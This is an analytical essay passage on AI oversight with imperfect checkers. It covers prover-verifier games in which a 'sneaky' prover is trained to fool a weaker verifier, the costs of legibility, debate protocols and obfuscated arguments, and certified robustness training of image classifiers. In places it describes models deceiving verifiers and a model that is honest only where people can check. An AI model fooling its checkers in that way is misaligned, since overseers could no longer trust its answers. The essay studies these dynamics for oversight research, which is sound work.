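| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.3 | −1 | −0.7 |

Training discourages the correct but unconvincing solution as much as the wrong and unconvincing one, and far more than the wrong solution that received a middling score from the verifier. An accurate answer matcher would have rewarded both correct solutions equally, however convincing they were. In RLVR, a correct solution loses reward because the checker makes a mistake, whereas here the designers built a penalty for correct but hard-to-check work into the reward.

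The penalty applies even when the prover makes no mistakes. If all four solutions in the table were right, the two with below-average scores would still earn −1. An answer matcher would give all four the same reward, so the problem would provide no learning signal.

A small difference in the verifier's scores can also have a large effect. Suppose the verifier scores ten correct solutions to one problem and gives the seven conventional ones 0.1 more than the three unconventional ones. The average is then 0.03 below the conventional score, so each conventional solution receives +0.03 and each unconventional one receives −1.

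On some problems, the rule can reward wrong answers more than right ones. If two wrong solutions have V′ of +0.5 and +0.3 and two right ones have −0.4 each, the wrong solutions receive rewards of −0.5 and −0.3, while the right ones receive −1 each. Training then shifts the prover towards the wrong answers, so the rule can reduce accuracy as well as variety. Kirchner and colleagues don't report how often right solutions received the −1, so the size of either effect in their experiment is unknown.

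### Putting correctness first

Kirchner and colleagues chose the −1 rule to put being convincing ahead of fitting the assigned role, because this helped training converge. They also tried a reward closer to the theorem. A solution that fits the role earns its verifier score, and any other solution earns −2, which in practice was below every verifier score. With the scores from the table, a helpful prover would earn +1.2, −2, −0.3 and −2. The right but unconvincing solution, at −0.3, now earns more than the batch average of about −0.8, so training encourages it.

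This version trained less well. The sneaky prover should need more steps to fool the verifier in each successive round if the verifier is improving, but the number of steps fell from the first round to the third and rose only from the fifth.

The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles. A verifier could then score well in training by recognising which role had written a solution, without learning to find mistakes. The researchers tested how easy it was to recognise the role by training a very small model to do it. Under the −1 rule, this model was almost always right by the end of the first round, but its accuracy was close to chance throughout the last round. Under the correctness-first reward, it could tell the roles apart easily in every round.

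The comparison doesn't establish that the −1 rule is necessary. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the verifier's mix of training data for the −1 rule and reused that mix for the alternative, and they never tested the alternative's solutions on people. The alternative might have produced legible solutions while losing less accuracy.

The correctness-first reward would probably not have protected variety for long, though, because once nearly all of a prover's answers are right, it also favours the right solutions that the verifier scores highest. But it removes the sudden drop at the average, so in the example of ten right solutions, the gap in reward between conventional and unconventional ones would be 0.1 instead of 1.03.

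### What people could check

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover only to reach right answers, using a program that compared its final answer with the answer key. Accuracy became high, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right answer.

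The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check would be most useful.

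Training with the verifier avoided this decline. Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they judged them as well as they judged the starting model's. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only to get right answers.

The size of that last gap is uncertain because Kirchner and colleagues plot the accuracies without giving the numbers. Kim and Lee report 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for right answers. OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy half as much as training only for right answers did. The two accounts are consistent if the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

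The human tests leave out the easiest and hardest problems. For each model, Kirchner and colleagues looked for one right and one wrong solution to every problem, but they excluded about a third of the problems because all 128 attempts were right or all were wrong. They also report overall accuracy, which combines wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted solutions, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer right solutions.

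Some of the other human results come from a pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy. This pilot produced the findings that people had more trouble spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, and that rewarding the verifier's score alone, with no role or answer key, didn't make solutions significantly easier for people to judge. The main results on the helpful prover come from the larger test.

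### How weak the checker can be

Kirchner and colleagues varied how much computing power went into the verifier's original training. They found that the method worked only when the verifier was weaker than the prover, but not too weak.

| Verifier's computing power relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, inaccurate provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Similar training behaviour across this range, with the helpful prover mostly improving |
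| Equal | Accurate provers but poor legibility, and a verifier that didn't become harder to fool |

In one example, a prover trained with the weakest verifier had to find the age of Shawna's father. He is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is three, so he is 45. The prover wrote many near-identical sentences about introducing useful concepts and notation, then answered 385 dollars. The researchers suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions at all. Its scores can still depend on style, so the prover can learn whatever style scores well.

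The researchers suggest that the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes when the models are the same size. A strong verifier may also follow solutions that people can't, which would explain the poor legibility. However, the human evidence for this case comes from the flawed pilot. The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

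Larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers solely to deceive each verifier. After the first round, none of these provers learned to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Some could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until round four.

A developer who uses this method has to choose how weak to make the checker, which affects which correct solutions it rejects. A stronger checker should accept more of the solutions that are hard to follow, including some that people can't judge.

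### Which correct solutions disappeared

The study has no measure of this, but OpenAI published one before-and-after example, using the problem about Shawna's father. The starting model wrote, in two lines, that Shawna is 3² = 9 years old and her father is 9 · 5 = 45. After five rounds, the prover described each calculation before doing it, restated that Aliya is three, and wrote 3*3 instead of 3². Both solutions are correct, but the later one is easier to check because 3*3 matches the problem's wording, "three times as old". Squaring gives the same number only because Aliya happens to be three.

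Few people would regret that change, because it alters how the model explains its solution but leaves the method and the answer the same. The same training could also remove a method that the verifier can't follow, or make the model fail on problems where only such a method works. A single example, chosen by OpenAI, can't show how common either was.

Kirchner and colleagues collected data they could have used to answer part of the question. In every round, they sampled up to 2,560 solutions to each test problem. For each problem, they combined equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was right. The verifier improved on this test over the rounds. But the test covers only the top-scoring solution, so a verifier could pass it while scoring most of the other right solutions below wrong ones. Sorting the right solutions by method, and comparing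 the proportions before and after training, would have shown whether any method was becoming rare.

Even that analysis might have found little on this dataset. Kirchner and colleagues describe the problems as relatively easy and their solutions as "quite standardized", so there were few alternative methods to lose. The experiment also used only problems with known answers, which the researchers needed to train the verifier to separate right from wrong and to check whether the prover had fulfilled its role. Problems with several very different proofs would better test for lost variety, but judging whether each proof is correct would be harder.

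Developers can avoid this kind of narrowing by training only the verifier. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) trains a checker for a fixed generator's reasoning and analyses the checker's soundness errors separately from its completeness errors. If the checker rejects a valid answer, that answer is lost, but what the generator writes doesn't change. The drawback is that the generator also never learns to write more clearly.

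### Newer models trained for right answers

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023 and has since replaced it with the GPT-5 and GPT-6 series. Current models write long reasoning before they answer and solve nearly all school mathematics problems, so repeating the experiment would require harder problems.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, examined whether newer models' reasoning is useful to weaker ones. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave a much weaker model longer and longer opening parts of each piece and recorded whether it could finish the problem from each one. The score for each of the 12 models is the weaker models' average success rate over all these lengths.

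Roytburg and colleagues report a weak negative correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and this score. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 on the score, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, third and fourth in accuracy, came first and third. Their published overall rankings give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with 12 models. The models also differ in size, training data and method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training for right answers the way Kirchner and colleagues' before-and-after comparison does.

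Kirchner and colleagues tested whether a reader can tell right solutions from wrong ones, while Roytburg and colleagues tested whether a weaker model can use the reasoning. Usefulness to a weaker model partly predicted how well weak models could check reasoning in mathematics and logic, but predicted this less well when checking depended on facts.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost through their method a "legibility tax". For the idea, they cite *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a 2022 post by Leike, who later worked on the prover-verifier study too. The post defines an alignment tax as any extra cost of aligning an AI system, and distinguishes lost performance, development costs and delays before release. A legibility tax is a form of lost performance, though the post doesn't use the phrase, which seems to originate with the later paper.

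Leike suggests measuring such a loss by the extra computing power needed to make up for it when the model is in use. With the 60% and 80% figures, and assuming that attempts are independent, two attempts by the helpful prover would include a right answer 84% of the time. Doubling the computing power would therefore more than close the gap, a tax of roughly 100%. The actual tax would be higher, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems and the system must still pick out the right attempt. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, which would discourage developers from training for legibility.

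Kim and Lee found a larger loss when they reproduced the game on open models. On 1,024 test problems, their starting model was right 9.6% of the time. Training for right answers alone raised this to 57.0%, but the prover-verifier game raised it only to 22.3%. The game produced a little over a quarter of the improvement from training for right answers alone, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Their prover was Llama-2-7b-chat, a much weaker model than GPT-4, and their verifier was about a fifth of the prover's size. They also changed parts of the training procedure, so the two losses aren't directly comparable.

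Neither study shows how much of the lost accuracy came from rejecting correct solutions. The −1 rule could explain some of the loss. Another likely cause is that one model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, so half of its training rewards wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this may be why the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, and Kim and Lee saw a similar decline. A run with the same verifier but separate helpful and sneaky provers would show how much of the loss comes from sharing one model.

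The apparent size of the tax also depends on which model the helpful prover is compared with. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. If that model had been as accurate and as easy to follow as the helpful prover, training with the verifier would have brought no advantage. They knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

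Both groups also note that the same text has to find the answer and justify it. A model may need false starts and shorthand to solve a problem, and a checker may score such text poorly even when it leads to the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues say their estimate of the trade-off may therefore be too pessimistic. Kim and Lee tested the idea by using separate models to solve the problem and explain the solution.

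## Separating the solution from its explanation, and answers with no short explanation

Kim and Lee tested a two-model arrangement in which a solver works in whatever way reaches the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution for the checker. This could keep the checker from rejecting correct answers that are hard to follow as first written, but it can't help when an answer has no explanation short enough to check.

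### One model to solve, another to explain

Kim and Lee first trained the solver to reach right answers, with no reward for clarity, and then left it unchanged. Next they trained a translator in two roles. The faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution and should keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong. The sneaky translator writes an argument for a wrong answer, and its instructions include the right answer so that it can avoid giving it. They trained the translator and a smaller verifier in alternating rounds, as in the original game.

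A faithful translator must keep even a wrong answer, so Kim and Lee needed their narrower definition of completeness, which doesn't require the answer to be right. They prove that if the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

The reward used in training is close to the earlier −1 rule. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a translation, measured in standard deviations above the average for four translations of the same solution.

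| Faithful translator's text | Reward |
|---|---|
| Changes the solver's final answer | −2 |
| Keeps the answer but scores no better than average | −2 |
| Keeps a right answer and scores above average | V′ |
| Keeps a wrong answer and scores above average | −V′ |

The flat penalty for correct but unconvincing text remains, but it now narrows only how the translator explains solutions. An answer matcher determines the solver's reward, so using an unusual method doesn't lower that reward. But a reader may never see the method, because the reward checks only that the final answers match, and a translator can therefore replace an unusual argument with a familiar one.

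As under the earlier rule, a wrong answer gets a higher reward with a slightly convincing explanation than with one that looks doubtful, so the translator has some incentive to make the solver's mistakes look plausible.

### What the accuracy figures leave open

The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for the ordinary prover-verifier game.

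The solver and translator were almost guaranteed to score nearly the same, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time. The 56.9% measures how many answers were correct, not how many the verifier accepted. Kim and Lee plot the verifier's average scores during training but don't report how many correct translations it would reject, so their results don't show whether translation reduces false negatives.

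The large gap between the translated solutions and the ordinary game has more than one possible cause. The solver could reason freely, while the ordinary prover had to write a clear solution from the first word, which Kim and Lee name as another possible main cause of the lost accuracy. Giving the ordinary prover a scratchpad hidden from the verifier would test this explanation. If that closed the gap, a second model would be unnecessary. The models were also small and old, and the problems were school mathematics.

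Kim and Lee didn't test legibility on people, so the evidence for it is a handful of sample outputs. One problem asks for the total number of books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first day and three times as many on the next. After eight rounds, the faithful translator states the 42, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same two steps and answers 126, so a verifier can tell the two apart only by doing the addition itself. Kim and Lee describe the later translations as shorter and more structured, but in this case the shorter text is harder to check.

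### What weaker readers can use

Other evidence suggests that brevity can make reasoning less useful to a weaker reader. Roytburg and colleagues measured how often a weak model could finish a problem when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. They found a correlation of 0.68 between this score and the length of the reasoning. Reasoning from Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh of 12 on this score. Reasoning from OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second, although the model ranked eighth in accuracy.

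The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. They could have scored well by copying an answer that appeared early, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the text before the right answer first appeared. The ranking stayed similar (its average correlation with the original was 0.84), and it stayed fairly similar after they controlled for length.

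In a separate test, a weak model judged whether complete reasoning was correct, after a larger model had inserted an error into some of it. On mathematics, the usefulness score correlated at 0.90 with the weak model's precision, the share of the reasoning it flagged that was actually wrong. When precision is low, much of what the weak model rejects is correct. On law-school logic puzzles, precision differed by 80 percentage points between the best and worst of the stronger models, while the share of errors caught differed by only 18. Reasoning that a weak model can't use therefore seems to lead mainly to false rejections rather than missed errors.

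These are correlations across about a dozen models, and they don't show that making a given model's reasoning more useful would reduce false rejections. The usefulness score also covers only problems that all 12 models solved, so it leaves out those that only the strongest models can solve. Developers can't count on existing reward models to preserve usefulness, because the three that Roytburg and colleagues tried gave correct solutions scores that were almost unrelated to it.

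On graduate-level science, usefulness and precision had no positive link after controlling for length. Roytburg and colleagues think the weak models lacked the facts needed to judge the reasoning, and explaining the steps more clearly wouldn't supply those facts.

### Knowing without an argument

A person can recognise a friend's face at once but usually can't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), distinguish knowledge gained by reasoning in steps from knowledge gained by generalising from data. They argue that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may rely on concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust them because they have worked before.

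Barnes later gave unsupervised translation as another example, crediting Christiano. A model can learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any translated pairs. Its translation of a sentence may be right, but the evidence for it is spread across all of its training text.

In such cases, a translator like Kim and Lee's has no short explanation to translate. Its reward would still favour whatever text the verifier scored highest, so it could learn to invent a plausible argument for an answer that the solver reached in another way. A sound verifier would reject the invented argument, and the correct answer would be rejected with it.

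### Obfuscated arguments

Other answers do have a step-by-step argument that is too long for the judge to read. Debate is one proposal for checking such arguments. Two AI models dispute a claim, breaking the argument into smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge the one part still in dispute.

Barnes and Christiano tried this with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have factors that nobody has published. A dishonest debater who denies that it has factors can pick a number X and claim that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also find the factors.

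They don't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater can offer a much simpler proof and might persuade the judge that any mistake in it would be easy to find. They found no comparable way to expose the physics arguments.

An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a flawed one. Suppose an honest debater gives a correct argument of 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and the opponent insists that there is an error somewhere. The judge checks 20 steps at random and finds them all correct. If one of the 1,000 steps had been wrong, the judge would still have missed it 98% of the time. The judge therefore can't tell the correct argument from one with a single error and has to accept both or reject both, and rejecting both means rejecting a true conclusion.

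Small doubts have the same effect. In the honest physics arguments, judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask. Even a judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 steps should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion, if every step must hold and the doubts are independent.

An argument that still holds when some of its steps are wrong is much easier to check. If the 1,000-step argument failed only when at least 100 steps were wrong, checking 20 random steps of a failed argument would find an error at least about 88% of the time.

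### Which true claims can win a debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make this kind of robustness a condition for winning. One round of their protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round and states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.

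A person judges the last remaining claim. The prover earns reward by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, which show up as inconsistencies between rounds or as a conflict with the person's judgement.

The estimator therefore doesn't have to find a hidden flaw. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true. The prover then can't reliably gain by challenging any of them, so an obfuscated argument brings it very little reward.

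A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a true claim by expressing a little doubt about every subclaim. The protocol guarantees an honest prover a win only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to such doubts. Suppose someone replaces the correct answers to the subclaims with random ones, each wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is stable with factor κ (ρ in the paper) if the conclusion then changes with probability at most

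κ × ε.

If two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies support it, so κ is 4. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a claim supported by 50 of 99 papers. One mistaken paper among the 50 overturns that majority, so κ is 50. For an argument in which all 99 steps must hold, κ is 99.

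The number of debates needed to catch a false claim grows roughly as κ to the power of the number of rounds. The table assumes three rounds, with every claim broken down in the same way.

| Form of argument | κ | Debates needed, roughly | Claims at the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | about 4 | 60 | 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
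| All 99 steps must hold | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

Debate saves an enormous amount of checking in the first case and none in the last. A developer must set κ in advance, and a true claim with no argument within that limit may lose the debate. These false negatives are systematic, affecting conclusions that rest on a long chain or a narrow margin but not those with many independent supports. A prover needs only one sufficiently stable argument for each claim, so training would reward it for finding such an argument when one exists.

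The guarantee against false claims, by contrast, doesn't depend on stability. Barnes similarly argued, in a discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the protocol, that the problem had always been completeness, because a judge can always stay sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes also objected that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. A July 2026 revision of the full paper corrected an error in the main theorem and redefined stability. Under the new definition, such proofs can qualify if κ is large enough, but with the drawback shown in the last row.

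The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that might come up. A model doesn't meet this condition if it recognises a right answer but can't break it into claims it can also answer, however stable the argument would be.

Nobody has established how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but a judge would need to know that the evidence is independent. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better if they had relied more on separate lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, proposed a test in which debaters argue over whether a textbook's proof of one theorem uses another theorem, and the judge can't see the proof. Debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence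 for that would look like.

A better protocol can't avoid this work without further assumptions. Li and colleagues designed one in which the opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive, and proved that it needs about as little work as possible if the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask for it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) finds a similar limit with a single prover. One of its methods checks a few human judgements efficiently, but only if the result would hold despite errors in a small fraction of them. Mathematical arguments can avoid this limit because a program can check each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for the rest.

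### A first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about passages several thousand words long. Both began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B. Stronger commercial models replaced the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement. The prover's rewards were mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the starting model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

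Guan and Hou conclude that models can't learn the theory's incentives through standard training, and that scale isn't the only reason. Their evidence is too weak to support the second claim. In the debate they print, the 3-billion-parameter prover wrote subclaims with little connection to the claim above them, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%. Models this weak can't play the game the theory describes. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 training steps, and the researchers kept all debates shallow to save computing power. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments or measure how often true claims lost, so the practical drawbacks of the stability condition remain unknown.

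*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a different form of debate, with more success. It found that debate kept the judge's performance stable during training, but the trained model's accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on verified answers.

### When to refuse an unexplained answer

In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI safety researcher Sam Bowman describes the hope that people will rely on an answer only when a human has fully understood why it is correct. People would use the model to reach that understanding and defer to it very little.

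This policy loses the least when the individual judgements are unreliable. Suppose a judge misreads 5% of papers at random. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, the judge will find a majority less than 60% of the time, so even a complete check would be weak evidence. If 66 support it, the judge will almost always find a majority. Rejecting the claim with 50 supporting papers loses a true conclusion, but one the judge had no good way to establish.

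Precise judgements and expertise that rests on long experience may have no short explanation. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check. A developer who refuses all such answers loses some of a capable model's usefulness, and if training penalises them, the model may also stop giving them. But a developer can refuse to act on an answer without penalising it in training.

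The choice in a given use depends partly on costs. Let p be the chance that an unexplained answer is right, B the benefit of using a right one and C the harm from using a wrong one. Using the answer is worthwhile on average if

p > C / (B + C).

If the harm and the benefit are equal, acting is justified when p exceeds 50%, so an expert's 90% confidence is easily enough. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, p must exceed 99%.

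Without an argument to check, the main evidence for p is the model's record on similar questions. It takes about 300 right answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, so a record can support routine uses more easily than rare, dangerous ones. A record is most useful where answers soon prove right or wrong. For example, a model's unexplained guess about which of several cheap experiments to run next can be valuable, because running the experiment tests the guess and a wrong one wastes little.

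A model's good record offers much less assurance if the model might be honest only on questions that people can check. Barnes and Christiano are concerned with this kind of case, in which a model recommends a plan while knowing of consequences that people would reject. An explanation that people can check is then worth far more, and so is refusing to proceed without one. But debate can't yet supply such explanations reliably. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things its case still needs. Even with that solution, it claims sufficient safety only for low-stakes uses.

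## Experiments on neural networks trained to be provably robust

When a language model becomes less accurate while learning to satisfy a checker, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the checker's false negatives. Researchers can measure this more exactly with image classifiers. The property they check has a precise mathematical definition, and they can train the same kind of network for that property with or without also making the property easy for a checker to confirm.

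The property is robustness to small changes. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Suppose a network gives picture x a score f_i(x) for each class i and chooses the class with the highest score. If the correct class is y, the network is robust at x when

f_y(x′) > f_i(x′)

for every other class i and every picture x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x. On a scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 2/255 lets each value rise or fall by two.

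An attack program can show that a network isn't robust by finding a harmful change, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is robust. A checker has to prove that no harmful change exists. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out an exact check, because these networks are fixed formulas. Such a check always finishes, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Practical checkers therefore calculate a range guaranteed to contain every score the network could give, and accept the network if the correct class wins throughout that range. The range usually also contains scores that the network never gives, so the checker rejects some robust networks.

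### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step of the network. For the function x − x, with x between 0 and 1, it returns a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, although x − x is always 0. The range is sound because it contains 0, but it is too wide because the method treats the two copies of x as if they could differ.

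The same thing happens in a very small network. Most networks in these experiments use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

computes 1 − |x|. Let a positive output mean class A and a negative one class B. At x = 0, the network chooses class A and keeps doing so for every change smaller than 1. For changes of up to 0.8, the interval method puts each ReLU between 0 and 0.8, and so puts the output between −0.6 and 1. Because that range includes negative numbers, the checker rejects a network that is plainly robust. It can confirm robustness only for changes smaller than 0.5.

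The verdict depends on how a network does its calculation as well as on what it computes. For example, replacing x − x with 0 would leave the output unchanged but make the interval bound exact.

Tighter methods track some of the connections between values. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of a network that finds the larger of two numbers by computing x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output can't exceed 1. Intervals give an upper bound of 2. The triangle method, which encloses each ReLU in the smallest possible triangle, gives 1.5. A method that also uses the other values in the same layer gives exactly 1.

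### Using the checker's bound as the training loss

Ideally, a developer would train a network on the most harmful change to each picture, but finding that change exactly takes too long. Adversarial training uses the worst change that an attack program can find, which may understate the true worst-case loss. Certified training uses the checker's bound, which may overstate it. With intervals, one step goes as follows:

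1. The training program replaces each pixel value with the interval from ε below it to ε above it.
2. It carries these intervals through the network, layer by layer.
3. It takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class.
4. It calculates the loss as if the network had really given those scores, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Training can reduce this loss by making the network more robust or by making its scores easier to bound. The network may therefore lose a correct classification because the weights that produce it make the calculated intervals wide.

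Interval bounds alone restrict a network severely, so many newer methods use a mixture:

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss from interval bounds.

The mixture no longer guarantees an upper limit on the worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a separate, sound checker tests the finished network. That checker starts from bounds like those above and splits the problem into cases until it reaches an answer or runs out of time.

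### What provability costs

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared the main training methods on the same seven-layer network after tuning each one carefully. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) used the same software and network design for a newer method, AD-CERT. AD-CERT first trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a second network to match the teacher's class probabilities while under attack. An interval loss keeps the second network easy to check.

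The table shows results on CIFAR-10, the small photographs in ten classes, with ε at 2/255.

| Training | Right on unaltered pictures | Right and withstands attacks | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| Certified, intervals only | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| Certified, AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |

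The "about 0%" is a rough figure. The checker failed on each of the first ten pictures after 1,000 seconds, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

Comparing the first two rows shows how much performance is lost by making a network robust, and comparing the second with the last shows how much more is lost by making that robustness provable. The next table does this for four settings, including the MNIST digits and TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. All four use the same adversarial method.

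| Pictures and ε | Accuracy lost to robustness | Further accuracy lost to provability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0 points | 0.7 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.2 points | 6.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.1 points | 10.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.3 points | 25.3 points |

Requiring provability lowers accuracy more than requiring robustness does in every row. The size of each loss depends on which adversarially trained network is used for comparison. With the teacher that Melis and colleagues used at 8/255, which was right on only 73.6% of unaltered pictures, the two losses would be 17.7 and 19.9 points.

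These losses can also be reduced. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the added loss was 21.7 points with intervals alone and 10.0 with AD-CERT. CC-DIST, another recent method in Melis and colleagues' comparison, reduced it to 7.6 points, and the share of pictures it certified was only half a point lower. At 8/255, a network designed to limit how fast its output can change beat AD-CERT on ordinary accuracy (54.8% to 53.7%) and certified accuracy (40.4% to 35.8%), though it did much worse at 2/255. Better training methods and designs might therefore reduce the loss further.

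In the first table, the false negative rate also falls while the checker stays much the same, as in the earlier example of conventional and unconventional answers. If the attacks found nearly every weakness, the checker rejected almost all of the adversarially trained network's robust classifications but only about 5% of AD-CERT's.

### Which pictures the checker rejects

Rejections tend to fall on the same inputs, even when the networks are trained differently. *CTBENCH* compared six networks, each trained by a different certified method, on 10,000 MNIST digits with ε at 0.3. For 452 digits, the checker certified none of the six. If the networks had failed independently at the same rates, essentially no digits would have been rejected for all six. Some of these rejections may not be false negatives, since it's possible that no network was robust on those digits.

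Certified training also has more trouble when classes lie close together, as De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. Some of their evidence comes from artificial data whose two classes are concentric spheres. In one experiment, the spheres' radii differed by 20 and each allowed change moved a point by at most 5, so a perfectly robust classifier was possible. Certified training still produced error rates up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training did on unaltered data, and up to 45 percentage points higher under attack. In another experiment, the difference between the two kinds of training grew as the spheres moved closer together.

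### Why a tighter checker can train a worse network

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds are worse to train with, even though they reject fewer robust networks. They trained the same small network on MNIST with each of five kinds of bound, at ε = 0.3. To measure tightness, they applied each bound to an ordinarily trained network and recorded how the share of certified pictures fell as ε grew. A higher score means that the bound certified more pictures.

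| Bound | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, so it certifies every network that intervals certify. With perfect training, it would therefore score at least as high as intervals. The training program must be failing to find the better networks.

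Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons. One is that some bounds jump as the weights change. An example is the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the weight that training adjusts. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, and intervals give exactly that. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a straight line, and it switches to a different line when w passes 0. Its lower bound on the output is 1 when w is 0 or less, but drops to w when w is above 0. If w is 0.1, training to raise the bound will increase w, because the bound rises with w there, even though lowering w to 0 would raise the bound to 1.

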